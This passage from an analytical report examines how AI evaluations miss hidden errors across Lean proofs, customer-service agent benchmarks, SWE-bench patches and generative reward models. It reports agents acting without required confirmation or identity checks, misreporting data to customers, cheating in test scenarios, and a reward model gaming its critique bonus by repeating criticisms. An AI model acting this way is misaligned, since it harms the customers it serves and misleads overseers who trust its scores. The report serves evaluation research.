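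In these cases every step of the proof is correct, but the theorem it proves is not the intended one. This fault resembles the weak software tests that Zhu and colleagues describe. It is easier to look for than an error in a long proof, because a reader only has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original claim. But the reader must understand both the mathematics and Lean.

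In ArXivLean, MathArena's formal benchmark, models translate results from recent papers into Lean statements, and a researcher with Lean experience checks each statement against the paper. A separate tool checks that the model being tested hasn't changed the statement to make it easier to prove.

On the 53 questions of the September 2026 edition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%. On that month's answer-only research questions, the same models scored 82.1% and 91.5%. The gap doesn't measure bad reasoning, because the questions differ and a model may have a sound argument that it can't express in Lean. Opus was behind on answers but ahead on formal proofs, which supports this reading, and Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that its lead may come from better coding. The scores also depend on the choice of theorems. The reviewer kept only those with proofs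 that could reasonably be written in Lean, and without that selection models scored close to zero.

Much new mathematics by AI still comes without a formal proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% included computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Readers have to check the other 400 or so themselves. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Those three are 0.4% of the total, but the true error rate could be much higher, because they include only what somebody noticed within a day. Lean would reject a derivation that depended on a wrong sign, but it would accept a wrong sign in the theorem itself if the proof established the altered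 theorem.

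## Agents that reach the right end state by a wrong route

Wrong steps are easier to find in an agent's log than in a proof, because a grader can compare what the agent did with what it should have done.

### One booking in τ-bench

τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, test agents in customer service. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written company policy and software tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that a correct run would have produced. Some tasks also check what the agent told the customer. The score is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

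Cao and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open Chinese model, scored 1. The customer had a business-class trip from Atlanta to Philadelphia and wanted the cheapest economy seats the following day.

1. The agent looked up the reservation, which the customer had paid for with a gift card.
2. It found a one-stop trip for $207 and said that the second flight left at 5:00 p.m. The search result said 11:00 p.m.
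3. It offered to put the refund on a travel certificate, which the airline's policy doesn't allow.
4. The customer chose the certificate and confirmed the change.
5. The agent tried the certificate and got an error. It then switched to the gift card without asking, and $2,580 went back to that card.

The agent used a gift card, but the customer had confirmed a different payment method, and the policy requires explicit confirmation before a financial action. τ-bench couldn't detect the missing confirmation because its answer key lists the same flights and gift card.

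The skipped confirmation did little harm in this run, because the gift card was the original means of payment and the simulated customer is scripted to accept refunds to it. The wrong departure time is worse, since a real traveler would have waited six hours longer than expected for the connection in New York.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao and colleagues' method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, compares parts of the log with each other and with the written policy. The examples below come from airline runs by Mistral-Large-3.

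| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | What the tools returned and what the agent told the customer | The agent quoted a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542 |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and what the agent said about it | The agent said Gold members get one free bag, but the policy gives them three or four |
| Policy compliance | The policy and what the agent did | The agent changed a trip's destination, which the policy forbids |
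| Execution consistency | What the agent said it would do and the tool calls it made | The customer agreed to a transfer to a human, and the agent never made it |

The gated score has six checks: these four, and two on service that test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions.

Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each task, with GPT-5 as the judge. The last column is the hidden-error share.

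| Domain | Model | τ-bench success | Gated success | Successes disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral beat Kimi by 7 points on the ordinary score but lost to it by 11 on the gated score. A shop that chose between them by success rate would pick Mistral, which fails a check in three out of four of its successes.

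The scores fall much further if a model has to succeed on all four attempts at a task. GPT-5 did so on 58% of retail tasks by τ-bench's standard but on 24% with the gate. Kimi's score fell from 31% to 4%, and Mistral's from 46% to 3%.

The researchers then read all 131 airline runs that had passed τ-bench but failed a check, and confirmed the failure in 124. The judge's mistakes included treating different wordings of the same rule, such as "forfeited" and "non-refundable", as different claims. Without the seven false alarms, the hidden-error share in the airline domain is about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral.

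This supports the flags, but it can't show how many violations the judge missed, because nobody reread the runs it passed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, so its 25% figure is too low if it overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes.

One of the confirmed cases also exposes a fault in the benchmark. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify for cancellation. GPT-5 rightly refused, but it also started a transfer to a human agent after she had ruled that out, which was a real breach. It then offered her a new booking. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking. The run passed only for that reason, because the answer key requires an unchanged database and a legitimate booking would have scored 0.

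### Why other audits find anything from 5% to 92%

Audits that forbid only a few specific shortcuts find fairly low rates of shortcut use. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had agents investigate 750 cases in real hospital records. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent can answer yes or no, or say that data are missing or that the record is medically ambiguous. For each type of question, clinicians listed three to eight prohibited shortcuts, such as inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone, or treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place.

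Their gated score, defect-free accuracy, counts a right verdict only if the agent took none of these shortcuts. Across 16 systems, accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and defect-free accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 points lower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost the least, falling from 76.1% to 71.3%, so about 6% of its right verdicts involved a shortcut. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, so its share was about 20%. The gap between the two systems grew from about 3 points to about 13. However, GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so its lead calls for the same caution as GPT-5's in customer service.

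Defect-free accuracy can still count a poor investigation as a success. In one case, a patient with liver disease had never had the fluid test that could confirm or rule out an abdominal infection, so the right verdict was that data were missing. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, and seven of those claimed, without a test result, that the infection had been ruled out. The other three gave the right verdict and took no prohibited shortcut, so they count as defect-free even though they met none of the five requirements for a sound investigation.

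Agents sometimes reach the right answer while skipping most of the procedure. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four open models written procedures from 12 kinds of business work and counted the runs that reached the right answer using fewer than half of the expected tools. These made up 2.1% to 4.5% of all runs, but they were concentrated in one domain, which resembles banks' background checks on business clients. In that domain, 31% to 49% of each model's right answers came without the prescribed checks.

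More precise instructions made DeepSeek V3.2 more likely to reach the right answer without following the procedure. When the procedures were in ordinary prose, the model got 61% of tasks right and skipped the procedure in 0.3% of those. Schabert and Peters then rewrote the procedures to specify exact tools, decision thresholds and exceptions. Accuracy rose to 83%, but the model skipped the procedure in 5.1% of the tasks it got right, because it could now infer some answers without running the tools.

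Releasing the instructions one step at a time cut that share to 0.2%, with accuracy at 78%. Part of the improvement follows from the design, because the server withholds the next step until the model reports on the current one. The improvement also depends on setting the threshold at half the expected tools. When the researchers required every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse with step-by-step delivery.

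Requiring the right steps in the right order disqualifies many more runs. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, studied agents built on GPT-5.4 that handle billing and phone faults in τ²-bench. Two of them separately listed the steps the policy required for each task, then agreed on a final list. An agent had to identify the customer, diagnose the fault before changing anything, get consent, apply the fixes in order, and check that they had worked. The process-valid rate is the share of all runs with the right result and every applicable step in order.

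PolicyGuide is a remedy that turns the policy into a map of steps. A second model follows the conversation on that map and tells the agent what to do next. The table shows results from 160 runs of each version.

| Version | Right result | Right and process-valid | Hidden-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 79 | 28 | 65% |
| Agent with a guard on changes to records | 88 | 21 | 76% |
| Agent with the map in its prompt | 78 | 63 | 19% |
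| Agent with PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 | 37% |

Putting the map in the agent's prompt barely changed the number of right results but more than doubled the number of process-valid runs. An outcome score would not have shown this improvement. The guard slightly increased the number of right results but reduced the number of process-valid runs. It steps in only when the agent is about to change the company's records, but much of the work on a faulty phone is guiding the customer through checks and settings.

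PolicyGuide nearly doubled the agent's correct results. The number that broke the procedure was almost the same, at 52 with PolicyGuide and 51 for the agent alone. The share of correct results with hidden errors therefore fell because PolicyGuide added correct runs that followed the procedure.

A narrower audit of telecom runs, which checked only whether the agent had made the necessary lookups before each change to a record, found no missed lookups for any system. Kang and colleagues don't take this as evidence of good procedure, because that audit can't represent conversations with the customer or the order of steps on the phone. In the other two domains, the same kind of audit found that the unguided agent had missed a lookup before 25% of its changes in successful airline runs and 48% in retail.

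The highest rate comes from the study with the longest list of checks, *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (Vo, Doshi and Sheinin, 2026). It tested agents that divide a company's revenue among nine software applications according to how much computing each one uses. A second task adds costs and productivity. Of 240 runs, 175 had the right final figures, but 162 of those (93%) failed at least one other check.

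Some of the other checks concerned stored results, so a fuller test of the end state would have caught those failures without any check on the route. Vo and colleagues therefore repeated the count with seven end-state checks. This time 164 runs passed, but 151 of them (92%) failed a check on how the agent got there, including all 109 that passed on the revenue task.

When every successful run fails the checks, the checks themselves need review. One frequent disagreement arose where nobody could sensibly divide a machine's memory use among the applications running on it. The evaluator expected zero, the tool could return the memory use of the whole machine, and the instructions didn't specify which value to store. Vo and colleagues treat this as a gap in the specification and say that a flagged run isn't necessarily defective. The number of checks also matters, because each one gives a run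 another chance to fail.

| Study | What disqualifies a right result | Share of right results |
|---|---|---|
| Schabert and Peters, DeepSeek V3.2 | Using fewer than half of the expected tools | 5% |
| Chatrath and colleagues | Taking a prohibited shortcut | 6–20% |
| Cao and colleagues | Failing any of six checks | 27–78% |
| Kang and colleagues, agent alone | Missing or misordering a step | 65% |
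| *Willful Disobedience*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Breaking a rule or departing from a predicted plan | 83% |
| Vo and colleagues | Failing any of 73 or 97 checks on the route | 92% |

### Harmful breaches and formal ones

*Willful Disobedience* got its 83% figure (48 of 58 perfect-score runs) using AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then checks the log against them. For the airline tasks, it extracted more than 100 rules about what the agent may say and the order in which it must act.

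Of the 723 violations that AgentPex recorded for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 449 were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbid this, but it doesn't harm the customer unless the software loses the text or the tool call. In another 11 cases, Claude did a sum itself when it should have used the calculator tool. One of these sums was $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct.

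In one perfect-score run, a customer with seven reservations asked Claude to cancel two that clashed with others, and Claude cancelled the right two. AgentPex marked the run down for four messages that combined text with a tool call and for remarks such as "now makes more sense", which Claude said of the customer's itinerary. It also flagged that Claude hadn't looked up the reservations again afterwards, a step in the plan AgentPex had predicted for the task. Checking again would have been prudent, but departing from a model's predicted plan is weaker evidence of misconduct than breaking a written rule.

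Other violations are serious. In seven instances, OpenAI's o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity, which neither Claude nor GPT-4.1 did. Yet o4-mini had the best average process score of the three, 62.9 out of 100 compared with 57.6 for Claude, partly because it never combined text with a tool call.

Procedure-Aware Evaluation has the same difficulty with severity, because its gate treats every failure alike. In one run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up and found that she was a regular member, then passed her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The database hadn't changed, so the run scored 1, but a colleague who trusted the note could have paid compensation she wasn't owed. The gate disqualifies both that run and one in which Kimi said that basic economy tickets can't be modified and left out an exception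 for cabin upgrades.

A skipped confirmation can be serious even when nobody objects to the result. The customer with the gift card would have agreed to the switch, but the agent couldn't have known that. Confirmation protects the customers who would have said no, and an agent that skips it will eventually act against the wishes of one of them. The rule against combining text with a tool call does not protect customers in this way.

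These studies don't show how often agents reach the right result while committing a harmful breach. Chatrath and colleagues come closest, because clinicians decided which shortcuts to prohibit based on the damage they do to an investigation. Their figure of 6% to 20% is therefore a better guide to how common serious faults are than the 83% or the 92%, but it comes from reviews of medical records and may not apply to customer service.

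### Counting root causes

One mistake can cause several checks to fail. If an agent on the revenue task stores the usage data incorrectly, a later check that compares the agent's calculation with the stored data will fail too. Vo and colleagues mapped these dependencies and traced each failure back to the earliest failed check behind it, the root failure. The average run had 6.34 failed checks but only 2.65 root failures.

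Tracing failures this way changes the number of errors per run, but not the share of runs with an error. Any run with a failed check has at least one root failure, so all 151 flagged runs would still be flagged. It also changes comparisons between agents. An agent that makes one early mistake that causes five later failures looks worse than an agent with three unrelated mistakes if a grader counts failed checks, but better if the grader counts root failures.

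AgentPex has no such correction. Its rules come from separate readings of the same instructions, so the ban on combining text with a tool call can appear in both the rules about messages and the rules about the order of steps. An agent that breaks the ban may then lose points twice. An invented value in a tool call can also fail the checks on the call, the plan and the final state.

Finding the root failure sometimes takes judgment. In the Atlanta booking, the agent wrongly offered the certificate, which led to the failed payment, and the agent then switched to the gift card without consent. The offer is the root on a map of dependencies, but the agent could still have asked before using the gift card. Fixing the offer would have avoided this situation without teaching the agent to ask. Vo and colleagues drew their map by hand and present the roots as a way to organize failures, not as proven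 causes.

### Software tests that accept wrong results

A customer service benchmark can list the correct end state, but a coding benchmark relies on tests because many different programs can fix the same bug. If those tests are the kind of weak checks that Zhu and colleagues describe, the recorded result can be wrong as well as the route.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and it tests each patch using only the test files that developers changed in the original fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran passing patches from three coding tools on the projects' full test suites, and 7.8% failed. They then generated new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't always an error, but of the differing patches they inspected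 by hand, 28.6% were certainly wrong. They estimate that together these gaps in testing raised the reported success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

*UTBoost* (2025) took a similar approach with extra tests written by a language model. It found 345 patches that SWE-bench had wrongly recorded as passing, and the corrections changed the scores of about a quarter of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

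A patch can also pass good tests and still be unusable as submitted. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR, which evaluates AI systems, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing patches that METR reviewed was ready to merge, because they lacked tests or documentation, or the code was poor.

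METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). Maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed patches by agents from 2024 and 2025, and would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the tests. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the original human fixes under the same review. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. Many rejections were also about the quality of the code, not what it did, so the estimate reflects unfinished work more than wrong results.

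*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

Tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that one of its models had not consistently solved. It found faulty tests or descriptions in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Because OpenAI selected problems its model had struggled with, 59.4% is too high an estimate for the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of it.

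OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which was one of its two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can supply the function name that a test expects, while a model that solves the problem on its own fails if it chooses another name. Tests that require a specific name also raise the hidden-error share, because they lower b, the chance that sound work is marked correct.

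### Grading the whole piece of work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work. On every task, all six fell short of the quality Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

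The index and the hand-graded work consist of different tasks, so the 17 points don't measure how much benchmark graders overlook. Part of the gap may come from skills the benchmarks never test. But some faults Epoch describes would be hard to detect from a final answer. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings.

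Cheating is a more deliberate kind of wrong route, and its frequency varies widely between models. The security startup Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios and published its results in *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures are shares of all runs, not hidden-error shares. They also measure something different from Epoch's grades, since GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than Claude Fable 5.2 but produced weaker work.

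## Reward models that choose the better answer for a wrong reason

A generative reward model compares two responses to a prompt and writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. Testers can therefore check the reasons, but most tests still measure only how often the verdict agrees with people's preferences.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that checking only a reward model's choice can miss. A user writes that a presentation went terribly. Response A sympathizes and offers a few tips, while response B explains that the fear of public speaking involves the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. The reward model correctly prefers A, but its reason is that A has a bulleted list and is easier to scan. By that standard, it would also prefer a cold answer with bullets to a kind one without them.

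A reward model that compares two responses has only two possible verdicts, so it is right half the time even when it can't tell which response is better, and it can write a plausible critique in favor of either one. In mathematics, developers can make guessing harder by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that developers can't do the same here, because the task is to choose between two responses.

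### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

Zongqi Wang and colleagues measured this problem on HelpSteer3, a collection of response pairs with human preferences and written reasons for them. They treated a model's critique as flawed if it differed too much from the human reasons. The table also includes each model's accuracy, which is reported elsewhere in the paper. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

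| Model | Right verdicts | Flawed critique, share of right verdicts | Flawed critique and right verdict, share of all | Right verdicts among flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 21% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 27% | 58% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 44.24% | 29% | 45% |

The paper is inconsistent about the denominator. Its introduction states that 20–30% of right verdicts came with flawed critiques, but two of the three published figures, which range from 26.10% to 44.24%, are above 30%. A later section labels the quantity as the probability of a flawed critique given a right verdict, which is the hidden-error share. The table's shares of all verdicts do fall between 20% and 30%, so the introduction probably quotes those by mistake, and the published figures refer to right verdicts.

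The last column shows g, the chance that unsound reasoning still gets the right result. The calculation assumes that every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique. Zongqi Wang and colleagues report that this was almost always true. The values are close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with open answers, the same researchers found that right answers with invalid solutions were extremely rare for every model. They attribute the contrast with the pairwise task to the number of possible answers. That probably explains much of it, but the tests also differ in difficulty and in the standard for sound reasoning. MATH-500 is easy for these models, and models make few hidden errors on easy problems in any format. Ren and colleagues' panel, for example, flagged far fewer solutions to easy problems, some of them from MATH-500, than to competition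 problems, which also have open answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each mathematics solution was valid, with a correct solution for comparison, but in the pairwise task it judged how closely a critique resembled what a person had written. A critique can be valid without that resemblance.

### How to judge a critique

Zongqi Wang and colleagues chose resemblance as their measure after comparing it with asking a model whether a critique was correct. They labeled 49 critiques by hand and counted how many labels each method reproduced.

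| Judge | Asked directly | Compared with all human points | Compared with the main human points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 42 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 38 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 37 | 36 |

All three judges did worst when asked directly. GPT-4o mini agreed with only 13 of the 49 labels, so reversing all its answers would have given 36. Perhaps most of the critiques were bad and it approved nearly all of them. If only 13 were sound, a judge that rejected everything would also have scored 36, the same as Gemini when asked directly. The comparison methods had an advantage because they gave the judge a human critique to work from. The sample is also small, so although GPT-5 mini scored 42 out of 49 (86%), its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 73% and 93%.

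The comparisons in the table use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, precision is the fraction of the model's points that match a human point, and recall is the fraction of human points that the model matches.

For training, a critique counts as sound only if its F1 score is above 0.5. This cutoff can reject a good critique. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, the judge is instructed to count that error as the only human point. A model's critique that identifies the error and adds two other important points has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3, so its F1 score is exactly 0.5 and it fails. If the measurement on HelpSteer3 used the same cutoff, some of the 26.10% for Gemini may be critiques of this kind.

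Lai and colleagues got a much lower figure for the same model on the same collection. They had Gemini 3 Pro merge the human comments on each pair into one reference explanation, then check whether a reward model's critique identified the factors that decided the comparison. They call the hidden-error share "spurious correctness", and their "fidelity score" is a gated score that requires both a right verdict and a matching critique.

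| Model, on HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts | Hidden-error share | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Changing the check roughly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's share, from 26.10% in the earlier study to 12.4% here. It also lowered the estimate of g from 54% to 31%. By this measure, Gemini's verdicts were usually wrong when its critiques missed the deciding factors, so those verdicts don't look random.

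All six models are within about 4 points of each other on verdicts, but their hidden-error shares range from 6% to 59%. Gemini 3 Pro's 5.6% is the least trustworthy figure, because that model wrote the references and judged the matches.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a critique can be valid without matching the reference. They argue that this matters little in practice because strong models have low rates, so their critiques tend to match the references. But the critiques could match because strong models share habits with the model that wrote the references, so a match doesn't show that other reasons are wrong.

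### Counting the human reasons a model recovers

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026) check models' reasons against human annotators' reasons one at a time. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and used GPT-5 to split the annotators' comments on each into specific points. They kept comparisons with three to seven points, with an average of 4.37. Each tested model then listed its own reasons, usually five, and gave its verdict. Another model scored how well each human point matched one of the tested model's reasons, from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match).

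A reason can match only one human point, so a model can't earn credit several times with one broad remark. Let Hₖ be the number of human points for comparison k, and Sₖ the highest total score that any such one-to-one matching can reach. Over N comparisons,

rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σₖ (Sₖ / Hₖ)

In one of the comparisons, a user asks for "powerful ads for Tips", with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit 100". Response A offers four slogans with hashtags, and response B offers three under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B and made four points:

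1. A never mentions the name "Tips".
2. A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads.
3. A exceeds 100 characters.
4. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both chose B, so an outcome score gives both full marks. The paper lists three reasons from o3-mini: B's heading mentions the limit, its emoji add appeal, and it labels its options clearly. None of these matches a human point, so o3-mini scores 0 out of 4. The larger o3 noted the missing name, the excess length and B's omission of playing in advance, and scores 3 out of 4.

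The example supports the distinction, since o3-mini relied on a heading that claims to respect the limit, whereas o3 compared the texts with the limit itself. *RightDiff* (2026), one of several later attempts to eliminate this habit through training, attributes such stylistic shortcuts in prompted judges to the lack of a structured procedure for comparing responses.

Still, the four human points are a questionable answer key. The third depends on reading "count limit 100" as 100 characters per slogan, hashtags included. By that count, three of A's four slogans are too long, but all four fit if the hashtags are left out. The fourth point is a fault in B, the winning response, so it counts against the verdict. A model that listed only its reasons for choosing B could therefore score at most 3 out of 4.

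### What a score of 0.4 means

Binghai Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best scored only about 0.4. The score is a form of recall that measures the share of the annotators' points a model found, so 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the model's reasons were wrong. If the annotators list five points and a model gives five reasons, two of which match, it scores 0.4 whether its other three reasons are true or false.

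The limit of five reasons also caps the score. If the annotators made seven points, a model with five perfect matches gets 5/7, or 71%. The instructions for splitting the human comments keep only faults, so a model gets no credit for explaining what the better response did well.

Human lists also leave out valid points. In one comparison, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. Thatcher's ministers included Geoffrey Howe and Douglas Hurd, and one annotator remarked that the first name should have been Douglas. GPT-5 discarded this remark as extraneous when it made the list. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it mentioned Douglas Hurd in its own reasons, but the list no longer had a matching point. It still scored 100% because its other reasons covered the three remaining points.

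The same kind of omission led to a zero in another case. A reward model correctly noticed that a response had misspelled a character's name, "Valencia", as "Valcia", but the annotators had listed other faults. On a programming question, a model also scored zero after praising a command that the annotators said was wrong. The score doesn't distinguish a true but unlisted reason from a false one.

The measure is better at ranking models than at estimating how many of their reasons are bad. Two different matching models gave almost identical scores, and the ranking stayed much the same on 207 creative-writing comparisons with other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). The clearest finding is that o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Both models wrote lists for the same comparisons, so omissions from the human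 lists are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Binghai Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with a wrong reason "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals. Their experiments don't test for hidden goals, and a model that relies on bullet points and emoji to choose an answer may just be a poor judge.

All of these studies rely on HelpSteer3, so their estimates are not independent. If its annotators tended to overlook some kind of fault, models that detected it would lose credit in each study.

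### Checks that need no human reasons

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to using human reasons as an answer key. A critique can differ from the reference and be valid, or resemble it and rest on unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, asks three things of a critique:

- Do the responses support its claims, and do its conclusions follow from them?
- Does it cover the differences that matter?
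- Do the claims that survive these checks support the verdict?

Sun and colleagues multiply the three scores and take the cube root, so a critique can't make up for a false claim by being thorough. Instead of human references, the method uses other models to list the important differences and check the claims. They acknowledge that these models' biases can affect the scores.

A simpler check is to swap the two responses and ask the model again. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave the right verdict on 63.9% of HelpSteer3 comparisons in the original order, but on only 45.2% in both orders, so it lost 29% of its right verdicts when the order changed. Qwen3-8B lost 18%. A sound reason for preferring one response doesn't depend on which comes first, so the verdicts that changed were unreliable regardless of what was in the critiques. Swapping can miss wrong reasons that don't depend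 on order, such as always preferring bullet points, which is the opposite weakness to comparing critiques with human reasons.

Editing the responses can reveal when a reward model chooses the better answer for a wrong reason. Sun and colleagues made small edits to one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important difference between the two. Llama's critiques repeated a claim that the edits had made false in 34.0% of cases, and Qwen's did so in 30.5%. In those cases, some of the critique didn't depend on what the responses said. After training with DeCert, the rates fell to 11.1% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen.

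### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

When Binghai Wang and colleagues trained their own reward models, they multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons. That score is higher when the reasons match more of the points made by humans and the matching reasons come early in the list. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong or if none of the reasons match a human's point.

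They compared this with rewarding only the verdict, using the same training procedure. The benchmark results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the larger of their two models. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences despite distracting style, and JudgeBench uses hard knowledge and reasoning questions. Both score only the verdict.

| Measure | Before training | Rewarded for verdicts | Rewarded for reasons and verdicts |
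|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench accuracy | not given | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy | not given | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |

The rise from 25% to 37% is the least surprising result, because the training rewarded agreement with HelpSteer3 annotators and the test measured the same thing. The model may have partly learned what these annotators tend to mention. On creative writing, with different annotators, it gained only about 1 point over the untrained model, although the model rewarded for verdicts alone lost 7 points. The benchmark gains are better evidence that the model became a better judge, since neither benchmark's score depends on sounding like a HelpSteer3 annotator.

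Rewarding only verdicts also changed the kind of reasons the model gave. Before training, 17.8% of its reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. After training, the share was 62.0% with rewards for verdicts alone and 0.05% with the combined reward. Rewarding only reasons also failed, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues used a milder version, in which a right verdict always earns a reward and a sound critique adds a bonus. Only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the bonus for the rest. They kept updating this second model during training because its predictions became less accurate as the critiques changed.

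The benefit is smaller than they report. They give an average accuracy of 64.8% over seven benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model with the bonus, compared with 61.6% without it. But the seven scores in their table average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. Accuracy did improve on all seven benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The model also learned to exploit the bonus itself. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the model produced very long lists of criticisms, which made matches more likely but lowered its benchmark scores. After they switched to F1, it learned during long training runs to repeat the same criticism, so they told the judge to score repetitive critiques as zero.

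Lai and colleagues found that rewarding only the verdict doesn't always make the reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, the hidden-error share rose from 40.0% to 46.9% for Qwen3-14B, even though accuracy improved slightly, but fell from 45.8% to 44.6% for Qwen3-8B. Also requiring a matching critique lowered the share to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B and 34.6% for Qwen3-8B.

A further experiment tested whether bad reasons matter to a developer who uses only the verdicts. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were almost equally accurate, but RRM-32B had the higher hidden-error share, at 59%. When each was used to train another model, rewards rose in both cases. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Across the reward models compared this way, the trained models' later results correlated at 0.95 with the reward models' gated scores on HelpSteer3 and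 at 0.37 with their verdict accuracy. The comparison covers only a handful of related models, so the exact correlations mean little. Still, a reward model that favors bullet points gives the model in training an easy way to earn rewards without improving its answers.

### Scoring a solution without the question

Many reward models give only a number, with no written reasons to check. Researchers can still learn what the number depends on by changing the input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. For models that score every step, they used the last step's score.

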